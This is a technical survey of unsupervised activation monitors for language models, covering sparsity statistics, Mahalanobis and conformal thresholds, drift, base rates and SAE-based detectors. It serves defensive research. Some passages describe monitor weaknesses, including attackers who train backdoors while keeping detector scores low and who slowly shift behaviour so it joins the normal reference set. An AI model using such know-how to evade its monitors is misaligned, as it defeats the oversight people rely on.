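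The models answered questions about three sets of facts. The easy set came from the training data, so the models could answer from memory. The medium set contained unseen facts that follow from chains of at least three relations, and the hard set contained unseen facts that follow from only one or two. Short chains were harder because many entities satisfy a short rule, so the same question has several valid answers. The hard set therefore tests how models handle ambiguity as much as how they reason.

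In the largest model, average top-5% energy rose from 30.3 per cent on the easy set to 30.5 on the medium set and 30.8 on the hard set. The smaller models showed no clear trend. A vector of Gaussian noise has a top-5% energy of about 28 per cent, so the model's vectors were only slightly more concentrated than noise. The half-point difference between the easy and hard sets is smaller than the standard deviation of top-5% energy across independent Gaussian vectors of the same width (2,048 coordinates), which is about 0.85 points.

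Jin and colleagues attribute the trend to familiarity. They propose that a model spreads information over many coordinates for patterns it has mastered and concentrates it in a few for unfamiliar ones. These averages give that account only limited support. Top-5% energy was 0.2 points higher for unseen facts than for memorised ones, but it also differed by 0.3 points between the two unseen sets. Familiarity alone can't explain the second difference, because the model had seen neither set.

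They also found two phases during training. In the first, top-k energy rose and effective rank fell, which they interpret as the model selecting a core set of useful features. In the second, top-k energy fell and effective rank partly recovered while accuracy improved or levelled off. They interpret this as consolidation, with the model spreading the same information over more coordinates.

The sum of absolute values followed the same course, falling sharply at first and then rising from about 1,587 to 1,619. A Gaussian vector with 2,048 coordinates and a root mean square of 1 has a sum of about 1,634. If the model's vectors also had a root mean square of 1, as they roughly would after a normalisation layer, their effective count rose from 0.60d to 0.62d in the second phase, staying close to the Gaussian value of 0.64d throughout.

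Jin and colleagues support the two phases with a simplified mathematical model in which the last hidden state changes during training as

dh/dt = −(effect of the training loss) − λh + (other changes)

Early in training, the weights that convert the vector h into predictions are small, so the loss has little effect on h, and weight decay (the term −λh) shrinks it. Later, a group of examples that remain hard makes the loss strong enough to enlarge h again.

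This explanation doesn't fit the toy models, which were trained without weight decay and so lacked the term that drives the first phase. That term, −λh, also shrinks every coordinate by the same proportion, which lowers the sum of absolute values but leaves every scale-free statistic unchanged. The term therefore can't explain the early rise in top-k energy, the part of the result that matters most for a sparsity monitor.

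The experiment gives another reason to remeasure normal values for each version of a model. On the easy set, the largest model's sum of absolute values rose from 1,608 to 1,616 over three successive checkpoints, even though its accuracy had stabilised.

### Instructions at the start of a prompt

A prompt's wording can change sparsity even when the task stays the same. In the RIDE experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues gave each of three models the same mathematics, formatting and common-sense questions, about 200 of each kind, with different prefixes. These included instructions such as "You are a Math Expert.", a tag naming the subject, and a placebo tag containing a meaningless string.

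Hoyer sparsity in the early and middle layers usually fell more with the instruction than with the correct tag. The placebo had almost no effect, so the tag's meaning must matter, not just its presence. The placebo is a weaker control for the instruction because it resembles the tag in length and format, while the instruction is a sentence of ordinary prose. The effects were much smaller or close to zero in the last third of the layers.

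This is nearly the opposite of the pattern for difficulty, which is clearest at the last layer. A monitor in the middle layers would be more sensitive to changes in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation), and one at the last layer to hard questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the common assumption that sparser activations go with more certain answers. In Qwen3-8B they found a modest relationship in the other direction. When a prefix lowered Hoyer sparsity more, it also tended to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that sparser vectors go with lower accuracy. But the correlations were close to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so sparsity can't serve as a general measure of uncertainty.

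When the prefix was a subject tag or an instruction, Llama and Qwen attended less to words that indicated the question's subject, while Mistral attended slightly more to them. The same harmless edit to a system prompt can therefore have different internal effects in different models.

### Language, capitals and reasoning

Text type affects the distribution of activation values, even when values from all coordinates are pooled together. In six small GPT-2 and Pythia models, this pooled distribution is enough to identify Japanese text very reliably and Spanish or all-caps text fairly well, but it only weakly indicates a text's subject. In four of the six models, a few extreme values identify the text type slightly better than all the values together, but in the two smallest Pythia models they are almost useless.

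These distributions depend on vector length, so differences in vector length may contribute to the result. Top-k energy depends heavily on extreme values. A monitor with an English reference set could easily mistake a Japanese prompt, or an angry customer's message in capitals, for an anomaly.

A model's own reasoning changes its activations too. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared models answering the same prompts with and without written-out reasoning. They used SAEs to identify features linked to reasoning, which became much more active in about the last quarter of the layers. The Euclidean length of the activation vector correlated with the activity of these features at 0.84 to 0.88 in four Qwen and Llama models. Vector length also differed between subjects and difficulty levels.

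They suggest that reasoning features add a part to the vector that is nearly perpendicular to whatever else it represents, so the squared lengths add. If a vector of length 10 gains a perpendicular part of length 5, its length becomes √(100 + 25) ≈ 11.2. To test whether the long vectors matter, they suppressed the tokens that had them in Qwen3-14B. Performance collapsed, whereas suppressing random tokens did little harm.

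A sparsity ratio might not reflect this change at all. The effective count would stay near 0.64d however much the vector's length grew, as it would for any features in random directions, unless the reasoning features favoured particular coordinates. A monitor should therefore record length separately in layers before the last.

The sum of absolute values falls if the vector becomes either shorter or more concentrated, so the sum alone does not provide evidence about sparsity. On DeepMath, it correlated with difficulty more strongly than top-5% energy did in the 1.5B model (−0.384), but less strongly in the 3B model (−0.076).

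### Recently learned material

Activations also depend on when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in sequence. The facts were about 16,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings so that the model could not use what it already knew. They then asked the model about these people and averaged its activations for each set. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay on a straight line in the order of training.

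Trained probes could also classify single inputs. They distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with more than 90 per cent accuracy, even though those people were not in the probes' training data. When the model trained again on one of the older sets, that set's average moved to the recent end of the line. The order also persisted through 30 further passes over all the data mixed together, after which the probes were still about 63 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

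This evidence concerns supervised classifiers and suggests that a single magnitude statistic would do worse. Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced their data to test whether activation magnitudes, losses or the model's confidence could explain the result, and found that none fully explained it. The information lies mainly in a direction in activation space, which a ratio computed on the coordinates largely does not capture.

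A detector that models the whole activation vector may also raise false alarms after fine-tuning. If its reference set was collected before the fine-tuning, questions about the new material may look anomalous only because the model learned the answers recently. Collecting a new reference set after each update would avoid this.

### What a monitor has to hold constant

Length is the most important thing to control for, because it varies so much between prompts and because, besides any effect on the last hidden state, it changes statistics that are averaged over tokens. Suppose the first token has a massive activation and a Hoyer sparsity of 0.95, while the other tokens average 0.25. The average over 40 tokens is then 0.268. Adding 13 tokens that also average 0.25 lowers it to 0.263, a drop close to the smallest typical effect in the RIDE experiments, although no individual vector has changed.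 Leaving the first token out of the average removes this problem.

Length can also make difficulty appear to affect the statistic. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with both difficulty and top-5% energy, that alone produces a correlation of 0.25 between difficulty and top-5% energy, close to the 0.271 that Jin and colleagues found in the 1.5B model. Comparing easy and hard problems of the same length would test this.

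Topic matters nearly as much, because a threshold that flags the intended share of normal requests overall can flag the wrong share within every topic. Suppose that 90 per cent of normal requests are conversation and 10 per cent are code, and that the statistic's mean is one standard deviation higher for code. A single threshold that flags 5 per cent of normal requests flags about 3 per cent of the conversation and 20 per cent of the code. If the mean for dangerous conversation is half a standard deviation higher than for normal conversation, the threshold catches only 9 per cent of it, less than half the rate at which it flags harmless code.

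Other conditions are easier to control in advance. The monitor should take its measurement at the same token position in every prompt and use separate reference values for each language, for each system prompt, and for reasoning versus direct answers. These steps don't control for difficulty, because operators don't know beforehand how hard the next request will be.

Evidence that attacks change a model's activations needs the same controls. Attack prompts are often longer than ordinary requests and written in an unusual style, so a fair test compares them with harmless prompts of the same length, topic and format. Jin and colleagues' pairs of true and false statements come close to this design. Pairing each attack with a harmless near-copy would show how much of the change the attack itself causes.

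## From a statistic to an alarm

To turn a statistic into an alarm, a monitor needs a record of the statistic's normal values, a score for how far a new input's value is from them, and a threshold for that score.

### The simplest monitor

The simplest monitor uses only sparsity ratios. Its steps are standard in anomaly detection, although published detectors usually apply them to richer statistics.

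1. Collect harmless requests that match the expected traffic in length and topic, and set half of them aside.
2. Run the other half through the model and record the sparsity ratio at a few layers and token positions, leaving out the first token and any massive activations.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the ratio at each layer and position.
4. For a new input, subtract the mean from each ratio and divide by the standard deviation. The result is a z-score.
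5. Combine the z-scores into one anomaly score, for example by adding their squares.
6. Score the requests set aside in step 1, and put the threshold at the value that 5 per cent of them exceed.

With invented numbers for three layers at one token position, steps 3 and 4 might give this:

| Layer | Normal mean | Standard deviation | New input | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 1.0 | 46 | −2.0 |
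| 16 | 46 | 1.5 | 43 | −2.0 |
| 24 | 44 | 2.0 | 47 | +1.5 |

The squares of the three z-scores add up to 10.25. If the alarm threshold is 9.1, set so that 5 per cent of the held-out requests score above it, this input raises an alarm, although none of the three values is remarkable alone. Adding squares is better at detecting deviations spread over several layers. Taking the largest z-score is better at detecting a big deviation at one layer, and would give this input a score of only 2.

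Matching for length and topic uses up data quickly. Dividing a thousand requests among five topics and four length bands leaves 50 in each group, and only 25 of those can be used to set the threshold. It is often better to fit a curve that predicts the ratio from length, and then standardise the difference between the actual and predicted ratios.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) follow similar steps with a richer unsupervised detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. At the last token of the prompt, they subtract each layer's activation vector from the next layer's. They standardise every coordinate of the difference and take the Euclidean length of the result, which gives one number per layer. They convert these numbers to z-scores and combine them. The calculation needs 200 clean examples and finishes before the model writes its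 first token.

The examples must come from the domain being monitored. Min and colleagues found that a general set of instructions did not work as a reference for email or for questions about code. Because hidden instructions make a prompt longer, they also checked whether their detector was merely responding to length. In every setting they tested, the pairs with a larger increase in length tended to have a smaller increase in score.

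Min and colleagues set their threshold to flag 10 per cent of normal inputs, but it flagged between 12.5 and 22 per cent. They attribute this to the small sample. However, sampling error should produce rates below the target about as often as above it. Part of the cause may be that they scored each calibration example using coordinate means and standard deviations computed partly from that example, which makes the example look slightly more normal than a new input. The simple monitor avoids this by setting half of the requests aside.

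### Unusual pairs

Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. At the points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), each value is ordinary on its own, since about 13 per cent of normal inputs lie at least that far from the mean. But the second point is very unusual, because its coordinates have moved in opposite directions. The sparsity ratio ignores signs, so it is 1.41 for both points, and both points are also a Euclidean distance of 2.12 from the mean.

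The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. For two standardised coordinates a and b with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

This gives a distance of 1.5 for the first point and 6.7 for the second. If the coordinates follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent of normal inputs are at least as far out as the first point, but fewer than one in a billion are as far out as the second.

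Σ is hard to estimate. With 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimated matrix has no inverse unless the reference set contains more vectors than coordinates. One solution keeps only the variance of each coordinate, but this diagonal version gives both points in the example the same distance, 2.12. Another, shrinkage, replaces Σ with a weighted average of the estimated matrix and a simpler one. Min and colleagues use the diagonal version within each layer and shrinkage across the 28 to 48 layers. Their detector can therefore respond to an unusual combination of layers, but not to an unusual pair of coordinates within a layer.

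Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) show how much the covariance can matter in *Trust The Typical*. They used a separate model to turn each text into a single embedding vector, and compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance from the safe mean gave an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the covariance, gave 0.944. These embeddings are not activations from a model being monitored, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

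### Early work on image classifiers and BERT

Lee and colleagues proposed a score of this kind for image classifiers in 2018, and others soon applied it to transformers. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used it to study how the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet process odd sentences. At each layer, they fitted a Gaussian to the activation vectors of all tokens in 1,000 ordinary English sentences. They defined a new token's surprisal as its negative log-likelihood under this Gaussian, which equals D²/2 plus a constant, and summed over tokens to get a sentence's surprisal.

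They tested the method on 67,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. At RoBERTa's second-to-last layer, the unacceptable sentence had the higher surprisal in 83.0 per cent of pairs. Accuracy fell to 75.5 per cent with a diagonal covariance matrix, and to 77.3 per cent when they scored each sentence by its most surprising token instead of the sum over all tokens.

In RoBERTa, the layer at which surprisal rose depended on the kind of error. Grammatical errors, such as "The cats won't eating the food", raised it from about layer 3 or 4. Most errors of meaning, such as a plane that laughed on the runway, raised it only from about layer 9. Implausible events, such as prosecutors accusing sheriffs, did not raise it at any layer. But RoBERTa's word predictions favoured the plausible version of these last sentences 94 per cent of the time, so the model's output evidently held information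 that this activation score did not capture.

In the lower layers, surprisal mostly indicated rare words, so a chemical name or a foreign surname could easily set off an alarm there. The study also compared each odd sentence with an acceptable near-copy, which is easier than judging a single input against a fixed threshold, as a monitor must.

Current detectors use models with 7 billion parameters or more instead of these small ones. They replace the sum over tokens with a score at the last token of the prompt or with SAE features. They also use explicit thresholds, which the 2021 study didn't need.

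### Other descriptions of normal

A single Gaussian describes one cloud of points, but normal traffic may form several. Suppose that a statistic is close to −3 for conversation and close to +3 for code, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A single Gaussian fitted to both has its mean at 0, so it rates an input at 0 as perfectly normal, although hardly any normal input has that value. A Gaussian mixture avoids this by adding up several distributions:

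p(h) = π₁N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(h; μ_K, Σ_K)

Each N is a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance, and the weights π add up to 1. The anomaly score is −log p(h). In the 2021 study, a mixture of eight Gaussians raised accuracy from 83.0 to 84.9 per cent. Li, Zhu and colleagues considered this gain too small to justify the extra training time.

One-class classifiers learn a boundary around the normal data instead of a distribution. A one-class support vector machine usually scores an input by its similarity to selected reference vectors h₁ to h_m:

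f(h) = w₁K(h₁, h) + … + w_m K(h_m, h) − b, where K(hᵢ, h) = exp(−γ‖hᵢ − h‖²)

Training sets the weights w and offset b, and inputs with a negative f lie outside the boundary. A deep one-class classifier, which Chen and colleagues use as a baseline, uses a small network φ trained to map safe inputs close to a fixed point c. Its anomaly score is ‖φ(h) − c‖². A network that mapped every input to c would minimise this distance on the training data but detect nothing, so training must prevent this.

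Johnston and colleagues tried two further scores that don't assume a shape for the reference data. The local outlier factor compares the density of the reference set around an input with its density around that input's nearest neighbours. The other score counts the SAE features active on the new input that were never active on the reference set. This count is easy to interpret, but it can't detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar features.

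### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a provable limit. They compare the score s of a new input with the scores s₁ to s_n of held-out normal inputs, and calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of sᵢ that are at least s) / (n + 1)

If the new input is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability that p is at most ε is no greater than ε. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) and *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describe this method, which uses separate inputs for calibration and for building the score.

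With 199 held-out normal inputs and ε = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when at most nine of them score at least as high as the new input. With n held-out normal inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 of them.

The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 199, the actual false-alarm rate is typically about 1.5 percentage points above or below 5 per cent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also describes a stricter method that keeps the rate below its limit for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets. This method requires a higher alarm threshold and usually more data.

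There is no such guarantee for detection. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for requests outside a service's intended scope. In one test, the normal inputs were newsgroup posts and the unusual ones were sentence pairs from a logical inference task. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 but caught none of the unusual inputs at its conformal threshold. The two results are compatible. If every unusual input scored higher than exactly 84 per cent of normal ones, the AUROC would be 0.84, but a threshold that flags the top 5 per cent of normal scores would catch none of the unusual inputs.

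### Subset scanning

An anomaly may affect only a few neurons, so a score that combines thousands of them can easily hide it. Subset scanning searches for the group of neurons that is jointly most unusual. Researchers first used it on image and audio networks, and *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to language models. The method needs only normal examples as a reference.

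The method first calculates a p-value for every neuron on every test sentence, by comparing the neuron's activation with its activations on the reference set. For normal sentences, about 5 per cent of these p-values should be below 0.05. For a subset of N p-values, of which N_α are below a level α, the anomaly score is

|N_α − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α))

The score is the excess of p-values below α, divided by its standard deviation under normal conditions. The search computes this score for levels of α from 0.05 to 0.5 and keeps the highest.

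Suppose a batch includes eight false statements, and each pushes the same 20 of a layer's 768 neurons into their most extreme 5 per cent of values. An extreme value in any one neuron is common. But the subset of these 20 neurons and eight statements has 160 small p-values where only eight would be expected by chance, so its score is 152/√7.6 ≈ 55.

A layer of 768 neurons has 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, far too many to try. Rateike and colleagues sort the neurons by the share of their p-values below α. The best subset for a given set of sentences always consists of the first k neurons in this order, for some k, so the search needs to check only 768 candidates. It then keeps the chosen neurons fixed, sorts the sentences in the same way, and alternates between neurons and sentences until the score stops rising. The result can be a local optimum instead of the best subset overall.

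The search selects extreme values, so even normal data can score high. In a single normal sentence, about 38 of the 768 neurons have p-values below 0.05, and the search can choose just those 38, which gives a score of 27. An operator therefore has to compare the score with scores from normal data. On a single input, the method does little more than count extreme neurons. It is more useful on batches, where it can look for groups of neurons that are extreme on the same sentences.

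### Values that are too typical

An input can also be anomalous because it is too close to the average. If normal vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their Mahalanobis distance from the mean is about 64, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, because thousands of small deviations add up to nearly the same total every time. Normal vectors therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, and almost no normal vector comes near the mean itself, even though the probability density is highest there. Ganguly and colleagues found such a shell in the embeddings of 10,000 safe texts.

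A monitor with only an upper threshold would treat a vector at distance 10 as exceptionally safe, though no normal input looks like that. Min and colleagues tested attackers who trained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off, while keeping the detector's score as low as possible. Such an attacker could accidentally lower the score below the normal range, where a lower threshold would catch the attempt.

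A sparsity ratio needs two thresholds because nobody knows in advance whether it will rise or fall. Jin and colleagues found sparser vectors on harder problems, but in the RIDE experiments, instructions at the start of a prompt made them less sparse. The usual solution is to flag anything in the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent of normal values. Squaring the z-scores, as the simple monitor does, has a similar effect.

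Using two thresholds makes the alarm somewhat less sensitive than using one. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a pair catches 8 per cent of inputs whose statistic has risen by half a standard deviation, compared with the 13 per cent calculated earlier for a single threshold. For a rise of two standard deviations, it catches 52 per cent instead of 64.

### Many checks on one response

A monitor that checks ten layers separately, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, flags 40 per cent of normal inputs if the layers are independent. Real layers are correlated, which lowers the figure by an unknown amount. Checking every token adds more false alarms and makes them more likely in longer responses. If each token has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000, a normal response of 100 tokens has about a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, and one of 4,000 tokens has a 33 per cent chance.

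Dividing the permitted rate by the number of checks is safe but wasteful when the checks overlap. It is better to set the threshold on whole responses. Suppose that k of n safe responses raise at least one alarm at some threshold. Schirmer and colleagues choose the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The conformal rule can also be applied to the most suspicious score in each response. This accounts for correlations between tokens without modeling them, but the calibration responses still need to be about as long as those being monitored.

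Requiring several flagged tokens in a row removes isolated false alarms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per token, the probability of three consecutive false flags at any given position would be about 1 in 8,000 if tokens were independent. Because they are not, the actual probability is higher. The rule also delays every true alarm.

An alarm meant to stop a response before it does harm has to go off in time, and AUROC does not measure timing. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses that fall into endless repetition. They set thresholds so that at most 5 per cent of healthy calibration responses crossed them at any point. Their main monitors were trained probes, not unsupervised detectors. In one model, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256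 tokens before the repetition began as the probe at the worst layer. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached the length limit also had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could never give a warning in time.

### Drift

Every threshold relies on future normal traffic resembling the reference set. If the normal scores rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms flags about 13 per cent of normal traffic. If they fall by the same amount, it flags 1.6 per cent. An operator will quickly notice the extra false alarms but might welcome the drop, even though the monitor has become less sensitive.

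Drift can occur even when the users and topics stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing a model's numerical precision or its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, shifted the scores enough to undermine conformal guarantees. The tests covered eight small models on four datasets. Lower precision directly changes the activations that a monitor measures. Temperature doesn't change the activations for a given prompt, but it changes the text the model generates, which affects later activations.

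The wording of requests can drift too. In one test, Li, Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 500 banking queries without changing what the customer wanted. The Mahalanobis detector flagged essentially all of the paraphrases. If customers began to write their messages with an AI assistant, such a monitor could flag nearly all of them.

Refreshing the reference set regularly keeps the threshold up to date, but recent traffic may contain attacks. An attacker who changes behaviour slowly could also cause the new behaviour to be counted as normal. Comparing the recent sample with a fixed, checked one would show how far the reference set has shifted.

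### One input or a batch

Johnston and colleagues distinguish online detection, which uses only trusted examples to score a new input, from offline detection, which also uses a collection of unlabelled new inputs. An offline detector can fit one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the new data, then score each input by how much better the second Gaussian fits it. Their offline detectors did modestly better on average, but a service that has to stop the first dangerous request can't wait to collect a batch of new inputs.

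Li, Wang and colleagues use a running test, which starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after every request. Suppose the normal alarm rate is at most 5 per cent and the test is designed to detect a rate of 20 per cent. Each alarm multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each request without an alarm multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. If the traffic is normal, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however often the operator checks it.

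If the true alarm rate is 20 per cent, the evidence reaches 100 after about 33 requests. The evidence tends to shrink if the rate is below about 11 per cent. The test therefore suits an account that starts sending mostly unusual requests, but not one harmful request among thousands of normal ones.

### When harm is rare

In the earlier example of a busy service, 1 request in 10,000 was harmful and the monitor flagged 5 per cent of the rest. If the monitor catches only half of the harmful requests, a million requests divide as follows:

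| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 50 of the 50,045 alarms are true, or about 1 in 1,000. If h is the share of harmful requests, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of true alarms is

ht / (ht + (1 − h)f)

Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. Even if the monitor caught every harmful request, only 1 in 500 alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000. Calibrating a conformal threshold at that level takes about 20,000 normal inputs, and few of the shifts described so far are large enough to cross that threshold.

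The original monitor can still be useful as a filter. Harmful requests are ten times as common among the ones it flags as in all traffic, and a slower, more accurate monitor would have to examine only 5 per cent of requests. If that second monitor caught 90 per cent of the harmful requests it received and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others, it would raise about 95 alarms, of which 45 would be true. This assumes that requests the first monitor misclassifies are no more likely than others to be misclassified by the second. The first monitor would still miss 50 harmful requests, and would not pass them to the second.

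## Anomaly detection within small groups of features

Chen and colleagues' unsupervised detectors rely on the sparsity of SAE features to choose which few of 16,384 features to compare with the reference set, without computing a sparsity ratio. Assuming sparsity in this way makes a richer detector workable than the monitors described so far, which compute sparsity as a number.

Comparing fewer features reduces noise. Suppose that normal inputs have independent feature values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an attack moves one feature by 5. The squared distance from the mean then grows by about 25. With 100 features, the squared distance of normal inputs has a standard deviation of about 14, and the detector's AUROC is 0.87. With all 16,384, the standard deviation is 181 and the AUROC is 0.54, barely better than guessing. Using fewer features helps only if they include the one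 that the attack moves.

### Local sparsity

Sparsity alone doesn't provide a short list of features. Each input activates only about 100, but different inputs activate different ones, so a varied reference set may activate thousands. Local sparsity is the stronger claim that similar inputs activate mostly the same features. Let φ(x) be the set of features active on a safe input x, and let x₁, x₂, … be the safe inputs whose feature vectors lie within a distance r of x's. Then

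s_loc = average over x of the size of φ(x₁) ∪ φ(x₂) ∪ …

and the claim is that s_loc is far smaller than the total number of features. For example, three questions about medicines might activate features {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}, which makes four features in all. Three unrelated questions could activate nine.

The idea comes from work on photographs in *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf et al., 2025), which trained an SAE with 4,096 features, 16 of them active on each image. Together, an image's 50 nearest neighbours could have activated up to 800 different features, but they activated only about 180. A classifier fitted to each neighbourhood needed only about 40 of these to match one that used the whole vector.

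The evidence from language models is less direct. Chen and colleagues counted how many principal components, or directions of greatest variation, account for 90 per cent of the variance in the features. In Llama 3 8B the count was 72 for all safe examples together and typically 22 within a group of similar ones, so most of the reduction from 16,384 occurs before any grouping. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, keeping the same 50 features for every group lowered the count from 78 to 18, and choosing 50 separately for each group lowered it no further. These results support low dimension better than locality. They also don't measure s_loc, because a single component can involve every feature.

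### The two detectors

The simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Let the model answer each safe prompt, take the activation vector at the last token of the answer, at one layer past the middle, and encode it with the SAE.
2. Divide the encoded examples into 50 to 200 clusters with K-means, which alternates between assigning each example to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its examples.
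3. Count how often each feature is active across the whole safe set, and keep the 25 to 400 most frequent. This list, called the mask, is the same for every cluster.
4. Encode a new answer and find the nearest centre, using all the features.
5. Add up the absolute differences between the answer and that centre over the kept features, and raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Suppose there are five features, the mask keeps the first three, and the nearest centre is (4, 3, 0, 0, 0). An answer encoded as (4, 9, 0, 0, 2) has a score of 6, all of it from the second feature. The fifth feature adds nothing because the mask excludes it, even if no safe example ever activated it. Johnston and colleagues' count of newly active features would include only the fifth.

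The learned detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, fits a separate mask m_c for each cluster c, chosen to reconstruct the activation vectors from few features. It then usually fits a small correction to the SAE's encoder and decoder for that cluster, giving E_c and D_c. Its score is the reconstruction error:

score(h) = ‖h − D_c(m_c ⊙ E_c(h))‖₂

where ⊙ sets the features outside the mask to zero. An unfamiliar feature can raise this score, because the cluster's mask leaves it out of the reconstruction.

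Both detectors need the end of the answer, so they can keep a harmful answer from reaching the user only if the service holds it back until it is complete.

### Results on six models

Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples per model, used 80 per cent to fit the detectors and kept the rest for testing. The examples included mathematics, code, exam questions, general instructions, the harmless parts of the safety benchmarks and the models' refusals of attack prompts. The unsafe test set had about 314,000 inputs per model, made up of requests for harmful content, hateful language, and attacks generated by eight methods. The table gives the average AUROC over these three categories, followed by the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture use raw activations, and the probe is a linear classifier trained on SAE features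 with unsafe labels.

| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.91 / 68% | 0.90 / 69% | 0.89 / 46% | 0.88 / 66% | 0.99 / 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 / 46% | 0.91 / 45% | 0.91 / 41% | 0.91 / 38% | 0.97 / 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 / 43% | 0.92 / 58% | 0.91 / 46% | 0.94 / 64% | 0.99 / 96% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.90 / 54% | 0.92 / 72% | 0.84 / 42% | 0.93 / 73% | 0.99 / 95% |
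| Gemma 4 26B | 0.86 / 26% | 0.90 / 64% | 0.90 / 64% | 0.86 / 62% | 0.98 / 94% |
| Average of these five | 0.90 / 47% | 0.91 / 62% | 0.89 / 48% | 0.90 / 61% | 0.99 / 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.76 / 29% | 0.79 / 36% | 0.76 / 26% | 0.78 / 34% | 0.98 / 88% |

The learned detector's AUROC is not far below the probe's. But at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector misses 38 per cent of unsafe inputs on the five larger models, while the probe misses 6 per cent. Even the best unsupervised method for each of these models trails the probe by 22 to 45 percentage points.

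The Gaussian mixture, which uses neither an SAE nor a mask, does about as well as the learned detector. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, by design or implicitly. This is hard to test, because any method that works could be said to exploit it implicitly. The ordinary methods also had about 165,000 examples to fit and at most 4,096 coordinates, which is at least 40 examples per coordinate. Local sparsity should help most when safe examples are scarce, but none of the experiments varied the number of safe examples.

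All the unsupervised methods did poorly on Qwen2 1.5B, perhaps because the unsafe answers differ from safe ones in a consistent direction without being unusually far from them. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the quality of the small model's representations, but this seems less likely because the probe could distinguish safe from unsafe answers, reaching 0.98 with the same SAE features as the two new detectors.

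The results also depend on settings chosen using unsafe data. Chen and colleagues picked the number of clusters, the size of the mask and other settings for each model by AUROC, and describe no separate set of unsafe examples for this. An operator with only safe examples would have no comparable way to choose. The scores vary widely with these settings. On Ministral, the simpler detector scored 0.91 with 50 clusters but 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, it scored 0.92 with a mask of 200 features but 0.38 with 50. On Gemma, training the SAE for twenty passes over the data instead of ten lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.63.

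### How much the mask contributes

Removing the mask from the simpler detector lowered its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.78 on gpt-oss and from 0.86 to 0.77 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. On Llama, the mask kept 400 features, and only about 66 were active on an average input, so the mask probably left out little. Chen and colleagues suggest that masks help larger models more because larger models pack more concepts into each activation vector. But gpt-oss and Gemma also have narrower residual streams than the 8-billion-parameter models, and their SAEs were trained with much stronger sparsity penalties, so size may not be the reason.

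The simpler detector also worked better with one shared mask than with a separate mask for each cluster. Its average AUROC on the five larger models fell from 0.90 to 0.79 when it used each cluster's most frequent features instead of those of the whole safe set. If locality were the main source of the gain, the separate masks should have done at least as well. They may have done worse because scores computed from different features are harder to compare against a single threshold.

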